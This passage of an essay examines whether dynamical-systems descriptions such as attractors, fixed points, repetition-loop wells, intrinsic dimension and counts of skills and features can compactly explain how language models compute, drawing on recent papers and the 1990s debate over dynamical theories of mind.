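The matrix M shrinks distances, so applying the map repeatedly takes every starting vector v to the same fixed point. Each concept has its own fitted map, but the model has only one set of layers, which must detect from the words "Mount Doom" that a question is about Middle-earth. An account that starts by choosing the map for Middle-earth leaves out that step.

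If each concept has its own attractor, the description also needs a list of attractors, which could be as long as the list of features or circuits it was supposed to replace. The results so far suggest the list grows quickly. English examples formed two attractors when they came from two collections with different styles. Python programs split into object-oriented and procedural ones. Arithmetic examples split first by the number of digits, then into addition and subtraction, and then by the number being added or subtracted. Three lengths, two operations and nine numbers would make 54 clusters, which is combinatorial growth.

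The splitting can go down to single examples, and a list with one attractor per example doesn't summarise anything. Chytas and Singh gave the model the same passages with ten different instructions and found that, at layer 16, the vectors clustered by passage.

The best reply is that a short rule might generate the whole list. Chytas and Singh compare the nested clusters to a fractal, a shape with similar structure at every scale. Repeatedly applying a few simple maps can produce an intricate fractal. If they found a few maps that generated all the clusters for arithmetic, the description would be short however many clusters there were. So far they have only observed the resemblance, and they say a full mathematical analysis is beyond conventional tools.

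### Models that do settle

Looped language models fit the theory of attractors much better than ordinary transformers do. They pass the state through the same block of layers repeatedly, so it makes sense to ask where the state ends up.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for 128 loops on school maths problems. The state settled quickly in Huginn-0125, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to loop, but kept drifting in Ouro. About 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle, although the exact figure depends on a cut-off the researchers chose by inspection.

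The state still changes within each loop. If one pass through a block of four layers returns the state to where it started, the state after each layer must be the same on every pass. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and the state moves through these points in order. Attention patterns also settle, so each layer ends up performing the same computation on every loop.

For some of these models, one loop has the form

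x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + g(x(t), e)

where t counts loops, e is the original input, A and B are matrices, and g is the nonlinear remainder. The model receives e again on every loop. Without g, the state would settle if all the eigenvalues of A were smaller than 1 in size.

To test whether this matters, Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which a single number, ρ, replaced the matrix A. The models ran for an average of eight loops in training and never more than 16. When the researchers ran them for up to 128 loops, the model with ρ = 0.25 kept predicting text about equally well, while the model with ρ = 1 got worse beyond the number of loops used in training. This is a success for a dynamical account, because one number determined whether the model kept working when it ran for longer than it had in training.

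That number says nothing about what the model will write. Leaving out g again and setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives

x* = (I − A)<sup>−1</sup>Be

This formula covers every fixed point, but each input e has its own. The formula is also only linear in e, and a linear function alone couldn't do much of what a language model does. Most of the model's computation must be in g, the part that makes the equation hard to solve.

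Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, designed a model to settle. A transformer, called the backbone, first proposes an output vector y<sub>0</sub>. A smaller network, T, then refines the proposal until it stops changing, at a point where

y* = T(y*, y<sub>0</sub>)

They compared different ways of giving T the proposal in a model with 60 million parameters:

| How T receives the proposal | Tokens that settled | Perplexity |
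|---|---|---|
| As the starting point only | 12.4% | 51.92 |
| Joined to the state at every step | 88.6% | 36.81 |
| Added to the state at every step | 99.7% | 34.05 |

If T receives the proposal only at the start, its update rule is the same for every text, and the fixed point may hardly depend on the text. Such a fixed point is useless for prediction, so the model would have high perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. To predict well, a model needs a fixed point for each token in each context, which is too many for anyone to describe the model by listing them.

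During training, the backbone also learned to output vectors that were already close to the fixed point. In a model with 770 million parameters, skipping the refinement barely changed the predictions. The predictions therefore come almost entirely from an ordinary transformer that runs before the dynamics begin, and the theory of fixed points doesn't explain how it computes them.

### Repetition loops as wells

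The most precise predictions concern models that get stuck repeating the same phrase. Farid treats such a loop as a well that the model has fallen into. To escape, it has to pick a token that breaks the pattern.

With a sampling temperature T, the softmax formula gives a token with score (or logit) z a probability proportional to e<sup>z/T</sup>. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Physicists use the same formula for a particle in a state of energy −z. Let Δ be the gap between the logit of the token that continues the loop and that of its best competitor. At low temperatures, the probability of leaving the loop at that step is approximately

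m e<sup>−Δ/T</sup>

where m is the number of tokens tied for best competitor. The gap acts as the height of the well's wall. With a gap of 2.33 and one competitor, the chance of escape is about one in 11,000 at a temperature of 0.25 and about one in 100 at 0.5.

Farid ran GPT-2 on 40 prompts, always picking the most likely token. The model ended in a loop on 37 of them, typically repeating about 23 tokens. The wells got deeper as the loops repeated. The median smallest gap within a cycle was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the context, which raises the probability the model assigns to the phrase coming again. The gaps eventually level off, so at a typical temperature a loop can last a long time but not forever.

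Three numbers per loop describe this: how deep the well is at first, how deep it becomes, and how quickly it gets there. With one more number for each model, Farid could predict the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of lasting a given number of cycles. The predictions were typically within 9–25% of the value calculated from all the logits for 4 to 256 cycles, but were off by 30–50% for a single cycle.

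Part of this success is guaranteed, because the escape formula follows from how samplers turn logits into probabilities and would hold for any model sampled this way, whatever it had learned. The discovery about language models is that the wells deepen and then level off. The theory doesn't predict which phrase a model will get stuck on or what it will write after it escapes. Farid had to run the model and look at its logits to find the depth of a well.

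Understanding the wells hasn't yet solved the problem either. Farid built three controllers from the theory, one of which raises the temperature when a loop begins. All three removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. According to Farid, this is because the controllers change only the noise and leave the repeated text in the context, where it keeps pulling the model back.

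Farid's survey of about 200 papers also lists fifteen concepts from the dynamics of physical systems and whether researchers have proved, measured or only conjectured a match for each in language models. For the passage of text through a model's layers, Farid found no studies of six of these concepts, including repeating cycles and sudden transitions between phases. For text generation, researchers have measured loops and how sensitive the output is to small changes. But they have only conjectured that prompts divide into those that lead to loops and those that don't, like the basins around attractors, and that a long coherent passage is a temporary resting state before the text drifts.

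### When the update rule is the complicated part

There is a more general reason to doubt that trajectories will explain language models. Physicists often want to understand the complicated motion that a simple rule produces. The equations for a double pendulum fit on a few lines, but its swings are so irregular that nobody can predict them for long. In such cases, studying the motion reveals things that are hard to see in the rule.

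A language model's update rule contains billions of learned numbers, but the trajectories it produces can be fairly simple, as when the model settles into a steady state or repeats itself. Most of what people want to understand, such as how the model retrieves a fact or follows an argument, happens inside the rule, which a catalogue of trajectories does not explain.

This objection is convincing for accounts of how a model chooses a single token. The short dynamical accounts in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* and Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's model both leave the hard part to a neural network, the first through its noise and the second through its backbone. The objection would be much weaker if someone found coordinates in which the rule became simple. For example, the motion of a conversation might be easier to describe in terms of topics and intentions than tokens. But none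 of these studies has found such coordinates for a whole model.

The objection is weaker when a model spreads more of its work over many tokens, because a theory of trajectories then has more to explain. Models that reason in writing read their own earlier steps, so a mistake or a habit can carry forward. Farid gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, maths problems with a fixed limit on how much it could write. It was most accurate at a temperature of 0.6. At lower temperatures, it repeated the same step until it reached the limit. Each pass through the layers only produces a reasonable next token, so this failure can't be found in any single pass.

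### What a coarse description can explain

Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, makes a philosophical case for studying trajectories even if they don't determine every output. Kelly is interested in behavioural modes, such as refusing, apologising or writing formally. One can ask whether a model tends to stay in a mode, whether it leaves gradually or all at once, and whether its history affects how hard the model is to move. Kelly argues that these questions can't be framed in terms of circuits, because a circuit has inputs and outputs but no modes to enter or leave.

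This seems too strong. Someone studying circuits can ask which parts of a model make it keep apologising after its first apology. But Kelly is right that the question concerns many tokens, and it is hard to answer from a diagram made for one prompt.

Kelly proposes measuring how hard a researcher has to push a model's activations to get it into a mode, and how hard to get it out. The ratio is the asymmetry coefficient:

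A = R<sub>out</sub> / R<sub>in</sub>

where each R is the size of the smallest push that works. Kelly lists four reasons a mode might persist, which lead to different predictions:

| Why the mode persists | Is leaving harder than entering? | How the model leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The context makes similar text likely | No | Smoothly |
| Training favoured entering the mode over leaving it | Only for modes such as refusal | Smoothly, but with more resistance |
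| The text so far reinforces itself | Yes | Gradually |
| The mode is a basin of attraction | Yes, for many kinds of mode | Suddenly, past a threshold |

Kelly proposes this experiment but reports no measurements. Kelly cites a study in which models pushed off a task returned to it while the push continued. A basin of attraction would explain the return, but Kelly acknowledges that the ordinary influence of the context might also explain it.

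The repetition loops show how hard it will be to tell these explanations apart. The barriers of Farid's wells deepen with time because repeated text builds up in the context, which is the third explanation, but the deepening could be mistaken for the fourth. A description in terms of wells can be accurate and useful even if the model's internal states contain no basin.

Kelly considers history the strongest test. If a model reached the same state by two routes and was harder to move after one of them, neither training nor the current text could explain the difference. But an ordinary transformer's predictions depend only on the tokens in its context, so two runs with the same context will respond identically to the same push. A difference could appear only if the contexts were merely similar, or if an earlier push had changed the activations the model stores for later tokens. In ordinary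 use, then, path dependence must come from the text in the context.

Coarse descriptions can still give answers that are hard to get from the parts. Farid measured how much each layer of Pythia-70M, a small model, stretches a small disturbance to its state. Training made the individual layers much more sensitive, but the sensitivity of the whole stack rose only slightly and levelled off within the first 3% of training. The direction that one layer stretches most is usually different from the next layer's, so adding up the layers' sensitivities would badly misestimate the sensitivity of the whole model.

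Stability is the best-supported case, since Blayney and colleagues could make a looped model stable or unstable by changing ρ, without knowing what it was computing. Repetition is the next best supported. Both descriptions are short because the questions are narrow. A complete account of a model's modes could be much longer, because modes may interact. For example, a formal apology may be harder to interrupt than either formality or apology alone. One asymmetry coefficient per mode might therefore not be enough, and nobody has measured the coefficient for any mode yet.

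## How many variables does open-ended language involve?

The dynamical accounts that explain a network's behaviour in most detail cover only a few variables, such as the five dimensions for judging a review or the four quantities for breaking a line. A single word in a novel can depend on many more. Suppose a passage ends "She slipped the letter back into the". The next word should grammatically be a noun, and it has to name something that can hold a letter and belongs in this room and this century. If she is hiding the letter from her husband and he is sitting at the desk, "drawer" may be wrong. Each consideration changes how much the others matter, and the next sentence may involve a different set. On this view, a short description either covers very few sentences or leaves out what determines the word.

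This objection works only if language involves a great many variables and those variables interact in ways that no short rule captures. The evidence for the large number of variables is much better than the evidence for irregular interactions.

### The dispute over dynamical theories of mind

Cognitive scientists had a similar argument in the 1990s. The philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed that people are dynamical systems, and that a few equations for continuously changing quantities would explain thought better than programs that manipulate symbols. He pointed out that thinking takes place in real time, in a body that always interacts with its surroundings, and that dynamics had already explained much of the rest of nature.

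One of the best examples concerned people wagging both index fingers. At low speeds, they can move the fingers in step or in opposition. As they speed up, the opposed pattern breaks down and the fingers fall into step. A single variable, the phase difference φ between the fingers, describes this:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

Moving in step (φ = 0°) is always stable, but moving in opposition (φ = 180°) is stable only while b/a is above 1/4, and this ratio falls as the fingers speed up. The equation predicts the switch from opposition to moving in step without describing individual muscles or neurons.

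Critics doubted that such successes would extend to more complicated kinds of thought. In *Doing without representing?*, Clark and Toribio (1994) described some problems as "representation-hungry". These include reasoning about absent or imaginary things, and responding to categories whose members have nothing physical in common, such as threats, which can include "Nice shop you have here". They were arguing against the claim, popular among dynamicists, that minds work without internal representations. Dynamical accounts of language networks don't make that claim. For example, a position on the sentiment line represents the verdict so far. But categories like threats are still hard to describe briefly, because the list of things that count as a threat may have no end.

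In *The third contender*, Eliasmith (1996) objected that dynamicists wanted models with few variables even though the brain has about a trillion connections. They therefore had to use "collective" variables that each summarise many things, and it was often unclear what such a variable stood for. A model with all the variables would be no better, since nobody could interpret a path through a trillion dimensions. Eliasmith also thought it unlikely that the insect-like reactions of the robots dynamicists admired would scale up to the thinking of mammals.

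Even a model of decision-making that van Gelder had praised needed new parameter values for each task, and its inventor admitted to having little idea which values were best. Van Gelder's other main example was the Watt governor, a device whose spinning weights rise and close a steam engine's valve as the engine speeds up. Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, argued that the governor was a poor model for a theory of the mind.

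The complaint about collective variables is weaker for artificial networks, because researchers can record every unit and work out what a collective variable summarises. The complaint about needing a new model for each task still applies. Van Gelder accepted that a person is many dynamical systems at once, with one set of variables for making decisions and another for moving fingers. That is reasonable, but a complete account would then be a list of models, one for every kind of performance.

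### Networks that learned some grammar

Jeffrey Elman was training recurrent networks on language while philosophers argued about whether dynamics could handle it. *Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) describes two of these networks. The first learned to predict the next word in 10,000 simple sentences made from 29 nouns and verbs. The input didn't mark words as nouns or verbs, but the network's states fell into separate regions for the two, with smaller regions for animals, people and things that break.

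The second network, which had 70 hidden units, learned from sentences such as "The boys who the dog chases run away". To predict "run" rather than "runs", it had to retain the information that "boys" was plural while it processed a singular noun and verb. It also had to learn which verbs take an object, and that "chases" has no object after it here because "boys" already fills that role. Its predictions matched the true probabilities fairly well, with an average similarity of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It could also handle new sentences.

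Elman then looked for these variables in the directions along which the network's state varied most. The second direction indicated whether the subject was singular or plural, and a combination of the first and third indicated the type of verb. In a plot of the first and eleventh directions, nested clauses traced similar paths, each shifted a little from the last. A researcher who kept only the top three directions would have missed most of that shift, just as the directions with the most variance did not capture the effect of "not" in the sentiment networks.

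Elman's experiment was good evidence that a dynamical system can learn grammar. The variables also interact according to a rule, since a clause in the middle of a sentence changes which noun a verb should agree with. But the vocabulary was tiny and the sentences had no plot or speaker. Elman described the rules of grammar as attractors, but he supported this with plots of the state's path rather than a search for fixed points. The experiment shows that a compact dynamical system can represent a few interacting variables of language, but not how many more there are.

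### Intrinsic dimension

One way to estimate the number of variables is to measure the intrinsic dimension of a language model's activations. The usual method, TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of points within a distance r grows as r<sup>d</sup>. If the points are evenly spread, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is

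P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ<sup>−d</sup>

In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is typically about 41% farther away than its nearest. In 20 dimensions it is 3.5% farther, and in 40 dimensions 1.7%. The method estimates the dimension, d, from the ratio of these two distances.

The estimated dimensions are low. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a peak of about 19 to 22 dimensions in each of six models whose vectors have 768 to 2,048 numbers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports 5 to 38 dimensions, for vectors of 768 to 4,096 numbers, on tasks such as classifying news stories and answering exam questions. Larger models didn't consistently have higher dimensions in either study.

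The dimension usually rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls towards the output. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension of LLM representations* (2026) finds the same peak for Wikipedia text, and a second one near the end in some models.

Much of the processing of language seems to happen around the middle peak. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, studied five models and found that the vectors in this stretch were the first to be useful for other language tasks. Researchers could also predict one model's vectors from another's there. Models that reached the high-dimensional stretch earlier were better at predicting text. Good language modelling therefore seems to go with an expansion in dimension, at least in the middle. The low dimension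 near the output is less surprising, because by then the model only has to choose a token.

There are several reasons not to read the estimates as showing that 20 numbers are enough to locate any state of a language model. If 20 were enough, Eliasmith's worry about trillions of variables would look exaggerated.

### Why a low estimate is weak evidence

The physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle showed in 1992 that a limited number of points can't reveal a high dimension. They were discussing methods that count how many pairs of points lie within a given distance. N points form about N²/2 pairs. If a cloud of points has d dimensions, the number of pairs closer together than a fraction ρ of the cloud's size is about

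(N²/2) × ρ<sup>d</sup>

Unless this is at least 1, there are no pairs at that distance to count. The highest dimension that the data can reveal is therefore about

d<sub>max</sub> = 2 log N / log(1/ρ)

Measuring how the number of neighbours grows with distance requires a range of distances. If the largest distance is ten times the smallest, ρ is 0.1, and one can't detect a dimension above about 12 from a million points.

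| Points | Highest dimension, distances spanning a factor of 10 | Highest dimension, distances spanning a factor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 27 |
| 1 million | 12 | 40 |
| 10 billion | 20 | 66 |

*Tracing the complexity profiles* used samples of 10,000 sequences. An estimate of 20 from a sample of that size would have to rely on a narrow range of distances. TwoNN can do this because it uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, so the limit doesn't apply to it directly. But if 10,000 points are spread evenly through a 20-dimensional ball, the point nearest the centre is typically more than 60% of the way to the edge. TwoNN assumes that the points are evenly spread over that whole distance. Boundaries and curvature can break this assumption, and in high dimensions they tend to make the estimate too low.

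This might also help explain why the estimates for such different models are all around 20. If researchers use samples of similar size, the samples could impose a similar ceiling on every estimate. Researchers could check this by testing whether the estimate keeps rising as the sample grows. *Tracing the complexity profiles* repeated its estimate on several samples of the same size, which shows only that the result is repeatable.

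A low dimension can also be correct even when the network stores many variables. The 3-bit flip-flop network stores three variables, but each of its eight attractors is a single point, with dimension 0. In a language model, a speaker's identity or a text's language may likewise put the state in one cluster or another without adding a direction in which it can move smoothly. If a point's nearest neighbours all come from texts in the same language with the same kind of speaker, those variables add nothing to the estimated dimension.

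*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) raises a more basic problem. Researchers can sometimes change the coordinates inside a model without changing its outputs. A measure of dimension that changes with the coordinates partly reflects the choice of coordinates. The paper also warns that different measures capture different things. In one earlier study, intrinsic dimension tracked how a model combined meanings, while the number of linear directions tracked more superficial properties of the text.

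The estimates do show that activations are far from filling the space available to them. They can't show that language has about 20 variables.

### A long list of skills

Another approach is to count what a model has learned to do. Eric Michaud and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), proposed that language modelling consists of a great many separate skills, which they called quanta. A model either has a skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also proposed that the skills' frequencies follow a power law, so that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to

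k<sup>−(1+α)</sup>

The hypothesis explains why language models improve smoothly as they get larger. If a model has learned the first n skills, its remaining error comes from the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to n<sup>−α</sup>. Thousands of small, sudden improvements then add up to a smooth curve.

To look for the skills, Michaud and colleagues took about 10,000 tokens that a very small language model predicted confidently. For each one, they calculated the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that token would push the model's weights. Tokens whose predictions rely on the same skill should have similar gradients, so the researchers grouped the tokens by gradient similarity. Some of the 400 groups made obvious sense, such as one of numbers that continued a sequence and one of newlines in text with a fixed line width.

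The group sizes fell off at about the rate the hypothesis predicts, with an exponent of about 1.24 instead of 1.08. This is suggestive, but the method can't count skills because the researchers choose the number of groups in advance. They also chose tokens that the model already predicted well, which left out most cases with several plausible continuations, where more variables probably matter.

If the hypothesis is right, the list of skills is extremely long. Assuming an infinite list and the α of about 0.083 that fits this family of models, the 2,400 most common skills would cover half of all uses, and covering three-quarters would take about 10 million. Each further halving of the uncovered share would require a list more than 4,000 times as long. A skill can also involve several variables. Breaking lines at a fixed width was one group among 400, and Gurnee and colleagues needed a long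 study and at least four quantities to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

Later work has done more to clarify the theory than to confirm it for language. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used an artificial problem in which each input names one skill and supplies a string of 32 bits. The network has to report whether three particular bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, and each skill uses a different set of three. They built a simple model of how a network learns such skills and fitted one parameter to the learning of a single skill. The model then predicted when a small neural network would learn each of five skills as they varied the training time, amount of data and network size.

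This supports the claim that separate skills can produce smooth progress. But unlike in language, every input in the problem calls for exactly one skill, so the skills can't interact. Michaud and colleagues found that as models got larger, error fell suddenly on some tokens and gradually on others, and they suggested that the gradual cases depend on several skills at once. Because models reuse parts, such as Haiku's addition features, a list of skills may also be much longer than the list of parts needed to build them.

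### How many features fit in a vector

A model with 4,096 numbers in each vector can store far more than 4,096 features if only a few are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) worked out how many in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* They assume that the model adds up one direction for each active feature and that the next layer reads a feature by taking a weighted sum of the vector.

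Suppose there are m possible features, of which at most k are active at a time. If the directions are chosen at random in a large enough space, nearly all of them will be almost perpendicular. Each active feature then disturbs the reading of another only slightly. If every such disturbance is smaller than ε/k, all k together can't disturb the reading by more than ε. Garg and colleagues showed that the number of dimensions this takes is at most proportional to

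k² log m

They also proved that no arrangement of directions can do much better. A more complicated way of reading the vector would need only about k log(m/k) dimensions, but a single layer can't easily carry it out.

The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of active features than with the number of possible features. Going from a million possible features to a trillion doubles log m, and so roughly doubles the dimensions needed, while going from 100 active features to 200 quadruples them. A language model can therefore represent a very large number of variables, but only if few of them are active at the same time.

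Capacity is only an upper limit, and what researchers find in models is harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues chose the size of Haiku's largest dictionary, a transcoder with 30 million features, so that number is not a count of what the model contains. Dictionaries can overcount by splitting one curve into many features, and they can also miss things the model knows. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in a dictionary of 34 million, although the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, could name them all.

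The various measurements differ by a factor of about a million:

| What researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension of activations at one layer | 5–38 |
| Features active on one token in Haiku | 235 on average |
| Features in Haiku's largest dictionary | 30 million |

These numbers don't contradict one another, though they come from different models and methods, and Haiku's features cover all its layers together. A model could have millions of features, use a few hundred on any token, and have those few hundred vary together in only a few dozen independent ways.

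### Simple in each context, complicated overall

A language model's activity might be low-dimensional within any one context, such as a recipe or a legal contract, even though all the contexts together use a huge number of dimensions. A dynamical account could then describe each context briefly.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, built a description of this kind for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B. They divided the activations at a layer into regions and gave each region its own small set of directions. An activation x in region k is approximately

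x = μ<sub>k</sub> + W<sub>k</sub>z + noise

Here μ<sub>k</sub> is the centre of the region, the columns of W<sub>k</sub> are its local directions, and z gives the position along each one. Some regions were broad, such as one for films whose local directions separated genres. Others were narrow, such as one for the word "National" whose directions reflected how the word was used in the text.

The regions are readable and can also be used to steer the models. In most tests, moving an activation towards the centre of a region steered the models better than sparse autoencoder features did. This is good evidence that local structure exists and matters, but weaker evidence that contexts are low-dimensional, because Shafran and colleagues fixed the number of directions at ten for every region, partly to keep training manageable. The noise term absorbs any variation those ten directions miss.

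The number of regions isn't a natural count of contexts either. The researchers tried about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000. As the number increased, each region tended to become narrower, and a concept such as emotion spread over several neighbouring regions.

The total description is long. Each region needs a centre and ten directions, so 32,000 regions need 352,000 vectors. At 4,096 numbers per vector, that is about 1.4 billion numbers for one layer of Llama, while the layer itself has fewer than 250 million weights. Even at one line of text per vector, the descriptions would fill about 7,000 pages.

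This map shows which region an activation is in, but not where the state will go next. With 32,000 regions, there are about a billion possible moves from one region to another. The effect of a word may also depend on the region. Llama has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. If every token had its own effect on the ten coordinates of every region, the table of effects would have about 41 billion entries, five times the number of parameters in the model.

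Llama can't contain 41 billion unrelated effects in 8 billion weights, so there must be regularities that a table wouldn't capture. The regions may be combinations of a few independent properties. If they came from 20 topics, 40 grammatical roles and 40 styles, 100 entries would replace 32,000. Factored representations offered this kind of saving in the synthetic-data experiments, and here it would apply to contexts. Shafran and colleagues found that neighbouring regions have related meanings, which shows some organisation, but they didn't test whether the regions factor in this way.

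Elman's second network gives a small example of switching that follows a short rule. It kept track of whether the subject was singular or plural until it reached the verb, then dropped the information because nothing later in the sentence depended on it. The rule "remember the number until the verb arrives" covers every noun and verb in the vocabulary. Grammar may provide many rules like this. It is harder to see what rule would cover a letter in a novel that becomes important again after 200 pages without a mention.

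The compromise therefore moves most of the problem of length from the contexts to the switching between them, which is the part researchers know least about.

### Do many variables mean many interactions?

As with the three counts, a million variables need only about a million entries if their effects add up, and the number of entries grows combinatorially only if the variables interact.

Only a small fraction of features are active on a given token, which limits how many can interact. Haiku's 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, but 235 active features form only about 27,500. Most of the possible pairs may never be active together. As with attribution graphs, this sparsity helps more with explaining one prediction than with explaining the whole model.

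How much the interactions add depends on how regular they are. In the sentiment networks, one formula covered nearly all the effects of modifiers like "not". Noun-verb agreement in Elman's sentences followed a rule that held for every noun. In the letter example, the husband's position at the desk matters because of a general fact about hiding things, which would also apply to a diary or a gun. A model that had learned this fact could use it in stories with different characters.

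Other interactions look more like lists. Idioms are one example, since nothing about "kick" and "bucket" predicts what they mean together. The inserted strings that disrupted Haiku's line-breaking are another. There could be very many such exceptions, even if each involves only two or three variables.

None of the three kinds of evidence measures interactions directly. Intrinsic dimension counts directions of movement, the skills hypothesis mostly treats skills as separate, and dictionaries list features without the rules for combining them. A more useful experiment would take several variables that a language model is known to track, measure how each pair affects its predictions, and test whether those pairwise effects predict what happens when three or more variables change together. If they usually did, the combinatorial part of the objection would fail, even with millions of variables.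 Otherwise, separating language into contexts would help only until there were too many contexts to list.
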